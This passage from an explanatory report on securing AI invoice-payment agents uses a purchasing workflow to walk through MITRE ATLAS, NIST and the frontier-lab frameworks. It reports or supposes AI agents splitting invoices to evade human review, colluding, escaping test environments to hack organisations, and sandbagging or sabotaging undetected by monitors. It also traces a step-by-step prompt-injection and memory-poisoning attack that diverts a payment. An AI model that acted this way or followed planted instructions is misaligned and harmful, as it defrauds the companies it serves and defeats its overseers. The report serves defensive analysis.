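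The team matched the steps of each incident to ATLAS techniques and joined them into a graph of attack paths. One file, *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, records the HiddenLayer incident in the format of Attack Flow, a MITRE tool for turning incident evidence into connected steps. Comparing the paths, the team found that common techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration.

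*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), MITRE's announcement of the work, says the team deduced "chokepoint techniques", evidently meaning these. The term goes a little further than the investigation, which showed that the techniques were frequent but not that every attack path must use them. As MITRE summarises it, the one-click attack got in through a forged web request and involved no prompt injection, so even a perfect filter for injected prompts would have missed it.

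Researchers were also behind all four incidents, which are therefore better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals prefer. MITRE nevertheless treats maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood, and its ratings can change within months. It rated the destruction of data through an agent's tools as "demonstrated" in February and "realized" by July. The February report offered no mitigation for changes to an agent's configuration, one of the common techniques, and listed only "Still Under Investigation".

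Among other weaknesses, MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and add-on output in the same memory without marking how trustworthy each one was. This weakness also matters for the purchasing agent.

### From a supplier's email to a fraudulent payment

Suppose an attacker wants to steal the $9,400 that the manufacturer owes its packaging supplier. The table matches each step of the attack to an ATLAS technique.

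| Step | What happens | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker reads a post on the manufacturer's blog about its new invoice agents | Reconnaissance | Technical Blogs (AML.T0000.002) |
| 2 | The attacker opens an email account under a name close to the supplier's | Resource Development | Establish Accounts (AML.T0021) |
| 3 | An email with hidden text reaches the inbox for suppliers | Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) |
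| 4 | The purchasing agent reads the hidden text and follows it | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| 5 | The agent saves a note that the supplier has changed banks and that staff have confirmed the new account | Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) |
| 6 | Two weeks later a genuine invoice arrives, and the agent proposes a payment to the account in the note | Execution | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) |
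| 7 | The proposal repeats that staff have confirmed the account, and the approving agent ignores the mismatch with the vendor database | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| 8 | The payment system sends $9,400 to the attacker | Impact | External Harms: Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) |

Step 7 is the hardest to classify because the attacker's text has moved from an agent that can't release money to one that can, which also resembles the Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation tactics. Two competent analysts could label it differently. Technique names also vary. The OpenClaw report calls the technique in step 3 "Prompt Smuggling".

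Some techniques don't appear in this attack because the company has limited what the agent can do. An attacker would normally want to learn which tools an agent has, a technique MITRE lists as *Tool Definitions*. The purchasing agent can't reply to email, so this attacker has to guess. The same limit makes it hard to steal data, because MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* needs a tool that writes somewhere the attacker can read, such as an inbox. The payment itself might carry data out if the payment system copies the agent's stated reason into the bank reference.

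An investigator can also use the sequence to decide where to look. On the day of the payment there is only a genuine invoice, a proposal and an approval, and the cause dates from two weeks earlier. Because the manufacturer logs every tool call, the investigator can trace the payment back to the saved note, and the note back to the email.

Some of MITRE's mitigations suit the manufacturer better than others. For prompt injection, MITRE recommends guardrails and restrictions on tool use when the agent is handling untrusted data. But every supplier email is untrusted, and the purchasing agent's job is to handle those emails, so strict restrictions on tool use would stop it from working. For poisoned memory, MITRE's suggestions include dividing the agent into separate components. The manufacturer could do that at step 5 by preventing the component that reads email from saving notes about bank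 accounts.

The ASI01 fix, in which the payment system takes the account number from the vendor database, would also stop this attack at step 8. The attacker would then have to corrupt the database, which neither agent can edit. ATLAS lists that technique as AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099).

### Conduct without an adversary

If the purchasing agent loses the same $9,400 by rushing through its backlog, with no attacker involved, the investigator will find no ATLAS technique that describes what the agent did.

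This limit follows from the catalogue's stated scope. MITRE describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques, based on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. All 16 tactic definitions begin with "The adversary". The "realized" maturity level also requires a threat actor, so a failure that agents produce by themselves could never reach it, however often it happened.

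A few ATLAS entries come close to covering agents that misbehave without an attacker. In Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103), an attacker launches an agent inside the victim's systems, and MITRE notes that the agent's autonomy "represents a loss of control for the adversary". The agent might then do things nobody asked for, but an attacker still put it there. Another entry (AML.T0108) covers attackers who use a victim's agent to carry out their commands, and it mentions agents that hide their actions from the user because the attacker told them to.

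The case studies have the same focus. CyberDefenders describes all 57 in the May release as attacks. One of its examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. In 2016, users deliberately fed it abuse.

A security team could still use some ATLAS terms to describe an agent that misbehaves on its own. An agent could carry out Modify AI Agent Configuration or Escape to Host (breaking out of a container) without an attacker, and tighter permissions would hinder both. The early steps of an attack don't apply, however, so detection rules for suspicious emails or unusual logins will find nothing if the first sign of trouble is the agent's own tool call. The manufacturer needs a separate test for this, such as giving the agents a backlog, a deadline and an invoice with no bank account on it, and checking what they propose.

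## Choosing controls with NIST documents

A developer who has worked through OWASP's list and ATLAS knows where the purchasing agent could fail, but still has to decide which safeguards to build and how an auditor could check them. NIST publishes documents for each stage of that decision, from organising the work to wording individual controls, but those specific to agents are the least complete.

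### What each document provides

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is the most general of these documents. It divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers who is responsible for a system and how much risk the organisation will accept. *Map* means describing the system, its purpose and the people it affects. *Measure* means testing the system, and *Manage* means acting on the results, including switching the system off if necessary.

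Mapping would show the manufacturer that nobody sees about 360 of its 400 monthly invoices before payment. To measure the risk, the company might send the agents 50 false invoices and count how many they pay. The framework doesn't set a limit for how many are acceptable, so the company has to set one, preferably before it sees the result.

A profile adapts a general framework to one kind of system. NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1, July 2024) does this for systems that produce text, images and other content. It names twelve risks and suggests about 200 actions for dealing with them. Four of the risks apply directly to the purchasing workflow:

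- confabulation, NIST's word for false output that a model presents with confidence
- information security, which includes prompt injection
- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying too heavily on a system
- value chain and component integration, which covers problems with components from outside suppliers

The other eight are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or capabilities; dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias or homogenisation; information integrity; intellectual property; and obscene, degrading or abusive content.

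Most of the twelve risk headings concern what a model writes rather than what it does, which is understandable for a NIST document from 2024. Confabulation covers a purchasing agent that invents a bank account number, but no heading clearly covers one that splits a $36,000 invoice into four payments to avoid human review.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025), treats predictive and generative models separately. It also distinguishes attacks by someone who prompts the model directly from indirect prompt injection, such as hidden text in a supplier's email. It overlaps with ATLAS but is closer to a survey of research. Because it discusses the limits of known defences, a developer could use it to question a vendor who claims that a filter stops all prompt injection. Like ATLAS, it is of little use for risks that don't involve an attacker.

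SP 800-53 lists more than 1,000 security and privacy controls, counting the optional additions that NIST calls enhancements. Federal agencies generally have to use it, while use by private companies is voluntary. NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting selections of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance produced by tailoring a baseline. With an overlay for single agents, for example, NIST would select and adapt the controls once, leaving each company less of that work to do. The trade publication DHInsights contrasts the overlays, which focus on implementation, with the Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI, a more strategic document that NIST is also writing.

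### The unfinished agent overlays

In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays, for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. Each would address risks to a model's training, deployment and outputs, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). DHInsights reported that NIST expected to publish a first draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025.

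By January 2026 NIST had released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay to discuss at a workshop. In October it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with the order on "super intelligence". Its project page then still offered nothing more complete than that outline, and both agent overlays remained proposals.

A vendor therefore can't truthfully claim that its product complies with NIST's agent overlay. It can say that it used its own judgement to apply SP 800-53 controls to agents, and the buyer should then ask to see how it adapted them.

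Even the finished overlays will have a limited scope, because NIST intends them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. If the purchasing agent pays a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived, nobody has stolen or altered any data, and every system still works.

NIST also launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to promote industry-led standards and open protocols for agents and support research on agent security and identity. Suppliers can take part in the initiative, but it is a programme of work and not a standard they can comply with.

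### Tailoring least privilege to the two agents

The manufacturer can tailor controls itself without waiting for NIST. Least privilege is a good place to start. SP 800-53 lists it as control AC-6, which permits "only authorized accesses for users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" that their assigned tasks require. An AI agent is a process acting on behalf of a user, so the control applies to it as written.

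Tailoring means deciding what the general words require in this system, choosing enhancements and filling in the values that NIST leaves open. The result for the purchasing workflow might look like this:

| Control | General requirement | Tailored requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6 | Allow only the access that a task requires | The purchasing agent submits a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, and cannot enter a bank account |
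| AC-6(7) | Review privileges at an interval the organisation chooses | Review them every three months and whenever staff change a model, tool or payment limit |
| AC-6(9) | Log the use of privileged functions | Log every approval together with the database record that the approving agent read |
| AC-6(10) | Prevent non-privileged users from executing privileged functions | The payment system rejects an approval that carries the purchasing agent's credential |

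The first row depends on how finely the company defines "access". If it lists only the systems each agent can reach, the purchasing agent looks well restricted, because it can't release money or edit the vendor database. The problem appears only when the company lists every field the agent can fill in. An overlay for agents would be much more useful if it required that level of detail.

The third row shows how a company can satisfy a control without getting much protection from it. The manufacturer already logs every tool call, so it would come close to meeting AC-6(9), even though staff open the log only when someone complains. Reviewing logs is a separate control, AU-6, so a buyer who sees AC-6(9) on a vendor's list should look for AU-6 as well.

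The approving agent's payment limits are also privileges, and the company can check them against its own records. If invoices of $10,000 or less have never totaled more than $31,000 in a day, the daily limit of $50,000 is at least $19,000 higher than the agent has ever needed.

Tailoring the control for each agent separately is still not enough. The purchasing agent can't approve payments and the approving agent can't read supplier email, but together they can make a bank transfer based on a sentence in an email. A multi-agent overlay would have to limit what the two agents can do together. One way is to let the approving agent see only the supplier number, invoice number and amount, without the purchasing agent's written reason. In the attack traced with ATLAS, that reason included the false statement that staff had confirmed the new account. However, the approving agent can now return a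 proposal with a question, and the restriction could prevent a useful answer, which may need more than those three fields.

### The definition of a control incident

Controls can fail, and an agent may find an unexpected way around them. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling such events. Over the summer, several AI companies had disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

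The practices deal with control incidents, the significant uninstructed actions described earlier. In the full definition from NIST and the other two agencies, the safeguards an agent compromises, whether explicit or implicit, must be ones the operator imposed to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation.

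In the purchasing workflow, the clearest example of a control incident would be an agent that splits the $36,000 invoice on its own initiative, since the $10,000 limit exists to bring in a human reviewer. If the approving agent sent the four proposals back, the event might be a "near-miss", one that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A payment of $9,400 to an account that the agent guessed is harder to classify. The agent broke the company's rule on checking accounts, but the definition sets no minimum size for a "significant" action.

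An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the agencies exclude payments caused by prompt injection. In the same footnote, they exclude the actions of a model with an intentional backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone planted to produce harmful behaviour. But they write only that such actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which seems to leave room for mixed cases. For example, an attacker might tell the purchasing agent to pay a false invoice, and the agent might then, without being told to, invent a reason to get the payment past the approving agent.

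The exclusion suits the agencies' purpose, because an agent that obeys a criminal needs a different fix from one that breaks a rule unprompted. But it also means an investigator often can't tell at first whether a control incident has occurred. The manufacturer would first have to search its emails and saved notes for an attacker's text, which might be weeks old.

A second footnote distinguishes a control incident, which has an AI system as its source, from a cybersecurity incident under the existing US definition, which has a computer system or its data as its target. The same event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's network without being directed to.

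Many events are either control incidents or cyberattacks, but not both. In a control incident, an agent might move physical machinery without authorisation, contact outsiders, exploit someone's configuration mistake or make unauthorised financial transactions. These transactions matter most to the manufacturer. A company whose incident plan covers only cyberattacks might treat an unauthorised payment as a bookkeeping error and never investigate the agent.

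The NSA (2026) press release defines the term more loosely, as any significant action by an agent that affects the real world and that the user did not intend. A payment caused by hidden text in an email would fit. An agent that disabled its monitoring in a sealed test environment might not, because nothing happened in the outside world. Contracts that use the term should copy the definition from the joint document.

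### The ten practices

The agencies group the practices into five stages. The last column applies each one to the manufacturer.

| Stage | Practice | Possible application |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Block network access except to the email inbox, vendor database and payment system |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Rehearse a wrong payment with finance and IT staff |
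| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Alert a person when several payments refer to one invoice |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Insert a test case and check that the alert arrives |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Keep the emails, saved notes and tool logs |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Revoke both agents' credentials |
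| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Repeat the failed case before restarting the agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Contact the unpaid supplier and the bank |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Decide in advance what to report and to whom |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish a short account without the supplier's details |

The agencies' main audience is organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, rather than the manufacturer. They say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers, but NSA's release strongly encourages every organisation that uses the technology to adopt them.

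Parts of the document suit an AI laboratory better than a company that uses an agent to pay invoices. One item, for example, is to watch for channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights, the numbers that define the model. A company that rents its model from a supplier does not hold the weights.

Several other items under the first practice would help almost any deployer. The agencies recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels "to prevent unauthorized coordination", which is a control against collusion, though the item doesn't use that word. They also recommend that an agent's instructions include the scope of the task and any restrictions. An instruction to clear a backlog by Friday includes a goal and a deadline but no limits. Adding "leave any invoice without a verified account unpaid" would make the agent less likely to guess, and an investigator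 could more easily show that a guess was uninstructed.

The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently, which is a stronger assumption than most companies make about their own software. The approving agent in the purchasing workflow should therefore not hold a credential that could edit the vendor database, since it might use that access even if its instructions forbid editing.

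According to Johnson, the document also warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models under test. The laboratories would find this hard to follow. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that they rely almost entirely on AI for this because researchers have too much data to read. The manufacturer doesn't have that problem, since its agents handle only about 17 small payments per working day and an employee could inspect a sample in a few minutes.

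The agencies also say that the laboratories should work with independent external auditors, and that executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project after learning the risks. At the manufacturer, the finance director would then decide when the agents can pay invoices again, rather than the team that built them.

### Guidance for companies that use agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its allied counterparts published in May 2026, is the closest government guidance for deployers. It advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice applies before any choice of controls, because a company first has to decide whether an agent should do the job at all. If the manufacturer keeps its agents, it could still follow the spirit of the advice by giving them only routine bills from long-standing suppliers,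 for the usual amounts, and leaving other bills to staff.

The May guidance mainly covers how to adopt an agent safely, while the October practices cover what to do when an agent has broken its limits. A deployer needs both, but has to adapt the October practices to a business that may have no AI researchers.

NIST has recorded some of the remaining gaps. In May 2026 it held a workshop on incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk". More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part.

 

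The resulting report, IR 8621, came out in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin that summarises it, says it covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The future work it lists gives a good idea of what participants found missing:

- an update to SP 800-61, NIST's guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents
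- resources to help model developers prepare for incidents
- better monitoring and collection of evidence
- ways to share information about incidents
- clearer responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users

The last gap would affect the manufacturer as soon as something went wrong. The manufacturer holds the emails, the saved notes and the log of tool calls, but the model's developer may hold other records, and only the developer can change the model. If they haven't agreed beforehand who investigates and which records each hands over, they will have to negotiate while the agents are switched off and suppliers are waiting to be paid.

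NIST's plans may not help much with losses of this size. In their workshop slides, Raunak and Cihon describe two streams of work, one on attacks against AI and one on misuse and malfunction. The second focuses on harm to national security and public safety. A purchasing agent that guesses a bank account has no attacker, so it falls outside the first stream, and it would rank low in the second.

### What the practices offer victims

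The October practices also drew criticism from Parnes, who argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that they leave the people and companies that agents harm "dangerously exposed".

The agencies took victims into account. The eighth practice is to coordinate with affected parties, and the second includes a recommendation that organisations create channels for affected third parties to report incidents. Under the definition of a control incident, severity also depends partly on the impact on external systems.

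But the practices are instructions for the organisation whose agent caused the harm. A company that finds an intruder in its network can't use a reporting channel until it has worked out that the intruder is an AI agent and who operates it. Because the practices are voluntary, the company also can't require the operator to set up a channel or answer a report.

Excluding instructed actions also means that a supplier's $9,400 loss can be a control incident if the purchasing agent guessed the account, but not if an attacker hijacked the agent. Ordinary cybersecurity incident guidelines should cover the hijacking, but the supplier has no way of knowing which procedure the manufacturer should follow.

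Victims can get some help from separate guidance on defending against AI-driven attacks, which CISA issued in December 2026 for government agencies and critical infrastructure (Eddy, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, 2026). Faster containment limits the damage from an intruding agent, whether or not anyone instructed it, but doesn't determine who pays for that damage.

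Parnes's criticism is therefore fair if it means that victims can't rely on the October practices for protection, but it would be too strong to say that the agencies left victims out. Voluntary guidance can't give victims a right to compensation, which has to come from law or a contract. A supplier that deals with the manufacturer's agents could ask for a contract term requiring the manufacturer to report a misdirected payment within two working days, keep the relevant logs and still pay the invoice, whatever caused the agent's mistake.

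## What AI laboratories' own frameworks cover

The manufacturer rents the model behind its two agents, so it relies on the developer to look for faults inside the model.

AI companies publish two kinds of document about agent risks. A frontier safety framework sets capability thresholds for a company's most advanced models and describes the safeguards that should follow when a model reaches one. An agent taxonomy lists ways a deployed agent can fail. Google (2026) mentions two frameworks with easily confused names, the Frontier Safety Framework and the Secure AI Framework, but only the first sets capability thresholds.

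### Thresholds at three laboratories

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explains the original reasoning. If a company's policy is that training a model with a certain dangerous ability is unsafe without certain protections, the company has a strong reason to get those protections ready in time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. The table compares three of these policies, using what appear to be the latest versions as of December 2026.

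| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Version | 2 (April 2025), with a rewrite under way | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and automated AI research | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research combined with misalignment |
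| Place of misalignment | Mostly in categories under research | Assessed in separate Risk Reports | In the same domain as AI research |
| What follows at a threshold | Safeguards before release, or already during development at the higher threshold | Risk Reports weigh the danger against the safeguards, with provision for external review | The company applies mitigations it has planned in advance |

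OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing way of causing such harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new way.

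Most of what this report calls scheming falls into OpenAI's "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds:

- *Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.
- *Sandbagging* means performing differently in a test than in real use, which makes the test result misleading.
- *Autonomous replication and adaptation* covers a model that survives, copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown.
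- *Undermining safeguards* includes deception, sabotage and "colluding with oversight models".

A fifth category covers nuclear and radiological weapons. Undermining safeguards is the category closest to the purchasing workflow, because the approving agent is an oversight model.

OpenAI does attach "potential responses" to these categories. For example, it may require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model has reached High or Critical in any tracked category. But among the tracked categories, only the High threshold for cyberattacks explicitly requires such safeguards, and only for large-scale use inside OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, calls it much better than the old one on misalignment but considers the proposed safeguards inadequate. A model that was good at deceiving its overseers but weak at biology, hacking and AI research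 would not trigger any of these safeguards.

Anthropic relies less on fixed thresholds than it used to. Its 2025 policy had thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February with version 3.0, which it calls a "voluntary framework". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has sections on safety recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and Risk Reports. Anyone who wants to know how dangerous Anthropic considers a misaligned model therefore needs the latest Risk Report as well as the policy.

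In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, GovAI welcomes the transparency of the reports but notes that they still depend largely on the company's self-reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to giving misalignment its own threshold. The framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further mitigation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced its third version, which added a level for harmful manipulation and also addressed misalignment, according to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks*. Version 3.1 then merged misalignment with AI research. This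 makes some sense because a model that does AI research would have good opportunities to sabotage it, but the combined category is less informative about agents that do other work, such as paying invoices. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers the update an improvement but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on the company's own judgement.

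### The first model to reach Critical

In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, a model in development, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. During a test, another of its unreleased models had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for about two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

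On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed that the model had reached Critical. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

In this situation, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but the September announcement still linked to the 2025 version. The company had meanwhile isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its saved versions, begun monitoring all its activity and required it to pass an alignment test before internal use. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on whether OpenAI may set the Critical standard outside the framework. OpenAI's leadership decides that, with oversight from a board committee.

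The Hugging Face incident showed that a threshold triggers a safeguard only if the company correctly estimates what the model can do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses about 20 percent extra computing power and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

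The manufacturer shouldn't rely on its own estimate of how harmless its agents are either, and could monitor them regardless. But an alert after 30 minutes would come too late to stop a payment that leaves as soon as an agent approves it, so the payment system also needs a check that runs before the payment is sent.

### Categories that come from law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have led OpenAI to assess risks that its own Preparedness Framework leaves out or treats as research. OpenAI responded to both in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and the new document as applying it to legal requirements.

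The governance framework covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, but a closely related risk has returned as harmful manipulation. The bar for harm is also much lower, and a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage meets it.

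Loss of control means that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI's definition includes a model that evades the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI divides the risk into three tiers:

| Tier | Ability to act | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but not at the level of a human expert | Deceives only in narrow situations with heavy prompting |
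| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Exceeds the best experts on most complex projects | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except those for self-improvement, and its approach to harmful manipulation is also exploratory. The law can therefore make a company assess a category of risk before anyone has a good test for it.

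SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those developers must publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. In the EU, the AI Act has imposed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Act as adopted lets the European Commission enforce those duties from August 2026. Providers can sign the voluntary code of practice to show how they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

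These duties don't apply to a company that only rents a model. The $1 billion threshold for harm also excludes losses as small as the manufacturer's. If a purchasing agent secretly sent $9,400 to the wrong account, its conduct might resemble theft, but the loss would be far below the threshold.

### Microsoft, Google and Cisco on deployed agents

Agent taxonomies have no such minimum, so they suit the manufacturer better. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) separates security failures from safety failures, and failures new to agents from those that already affected other AI systems. The safety failures include invented information and misread instructions, so they would cover a bank account number that the purchasing agent guessed.

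Google's Secure AI Framework is mainly about security. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) summarises the risks in Google's framework as poisoned data, prompt injection, theft of or tampering with a model, and insecure output. Google's own list also includes Rogue Actions, which covers an agent's accidental actions as well as malicious ones. Microsoft and Google therefore both cover an agent's mistakes, but this does not give them a test for an agent that hides its aims.

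Cisco's framework, described in the report by Chang and colleagues, is larger. It sorts attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Cisco defines an objective as something an attacker wants to achieve, so an agent that misbehaves unprompted does not fit easily into this part of the framework. Cisco also lists 25 types of harmful content, which can occur without an attack. A guessed account number could count as "Hallucinations / Misinformation", but that label describes the false number, not the payment that followed.

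Chang and colleagues name "multi-agent collusion" among the risks in their abstract, but no entry in their full list has that name. The closest two are attacks in which several agents help break a model's restrictions and attacks in which an outsider introduces a rogue agent. Neither entry would cover the purchasing agent and its approver cooperating against the company on their own. Cisco planned to add a separate taxonomy for agents.

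Chang and colleagues accept that OWASP's lists turn scattered research into categories that teams can test. They criticise the lists for covering only ten risks, including little on the stages of a system's life before and after deployment, and largely omitting harmful content. They also think the lists give too little detail about how attacks unfold and are hard to turn into controls.

The complaint about scope is correct, although a top-ten list is short on purpose. The complaint about controls is weaker, because OWASP recommends defences for its entries, and eight of the ten entries led to a specific change in the purchasing workflow. Chang and colleagues also concede that the first release of their own framework doesn't comprehensively map its objectives to controls.

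A table in the Cisco report compares frameworks on seven dimensions. Cisco rates OWASP "yes" on one, "partial" on three and "no" on three, and rates its own framework "yes" on all seven. Cisco chose the dimensions and sells security products, and the table gives no scoring rule that an outsider could apply, so buyers have reason not to treat it as a measurement of coverage.

Cisco calls technique AITech-1.3 "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the body of its report but "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix. Anyone who matches Cisco's list to another framework should therefore copy the name along with the number.

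### Who is responsible for scheming

In practice, scheming is mainly the model developer's problem, while the company that deploys an agent works from a security list. This division makes sense up to a point, because the developer can change the training, compare versions of a model and read large amounts of its reasoning. The manufacturer can check only its logs and about 400 invoices a month, where an agent that schemed well would leave few signs.

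However, the deployer controls some of the protection. OpenAI's framework describes five arguments that a developer might use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm:

- The model can't carry out the harmful task on its own.
- It applies human values even in new situations.
- It follows instructions that rule the harm out.
- People and other AI systems detect harmful actions and stop them.
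- The surrounding system gives it no means of causing the harm.

The manufacturer can't establish the first three for a model it rents, but it can do a lot about the last two. For example, the ASI01 fix, in which the payment system looks up the account number, works regardless of what the agents are trying to do.

The division leaves a gap between the two kinds of document. For example, a model that quietly cheats its user out of small sums does too little harm to be covered by the laboratories' frameworks. ATLAS does not cover it either, and OWASP's ASI10 names such behaviour but gives no test for it. Developers do study misconduct below their thresholds, and they usually publish the results in the system card, a report released with a new model.

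### What the manufacturer can learn from a system card

Suppose that both agents run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports automated tests of indirect prompt injection, the type of attack that uses hidden instructions in content such as supplier emails. The rate at which the model resisted these attacks rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so its failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, a factor of about 18.

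That would make a large difference against a persistent attacker. If someone sent 100 malicious emails, and each had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.9979^100 ≈ 0.19, or 19 percent.

At the earlier failure rate, it would be 98 percent. Even 19 percent is too high for an agent that can choose where money goes.

The real figure could be higher or lower. OpenAI trained the model against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used GPT-Red's evaluations for this test, so an unfamiliar kind of attack might succeed more often. But a typical invoice fraudster may be less skilled than GPT-Red.

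The card also gives some evidence about how Astra misbehaves when no attacker is involved. In simulated browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. These results are encouraging, but the coding result may not carry over to paying invoices, and the remaining flags may still be too many for work involving a company's finances.

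OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the card, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers instructed the model to evade monitors, it could sandbag without detection and sometimes get away with sabotage. This comes close to Tier 2 for loss of control, but that tier's description specifies reliable evasion, and Astra's sabotage escaped detection only some of the time.

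Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes a further admission from the card that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is very worried that Astra is already doing this on safety tasks it doesn't like. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the company told Astra to evade monitors, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But that comparison also relies on tests, which are harder to trust when a model can hide its behaviour in them.

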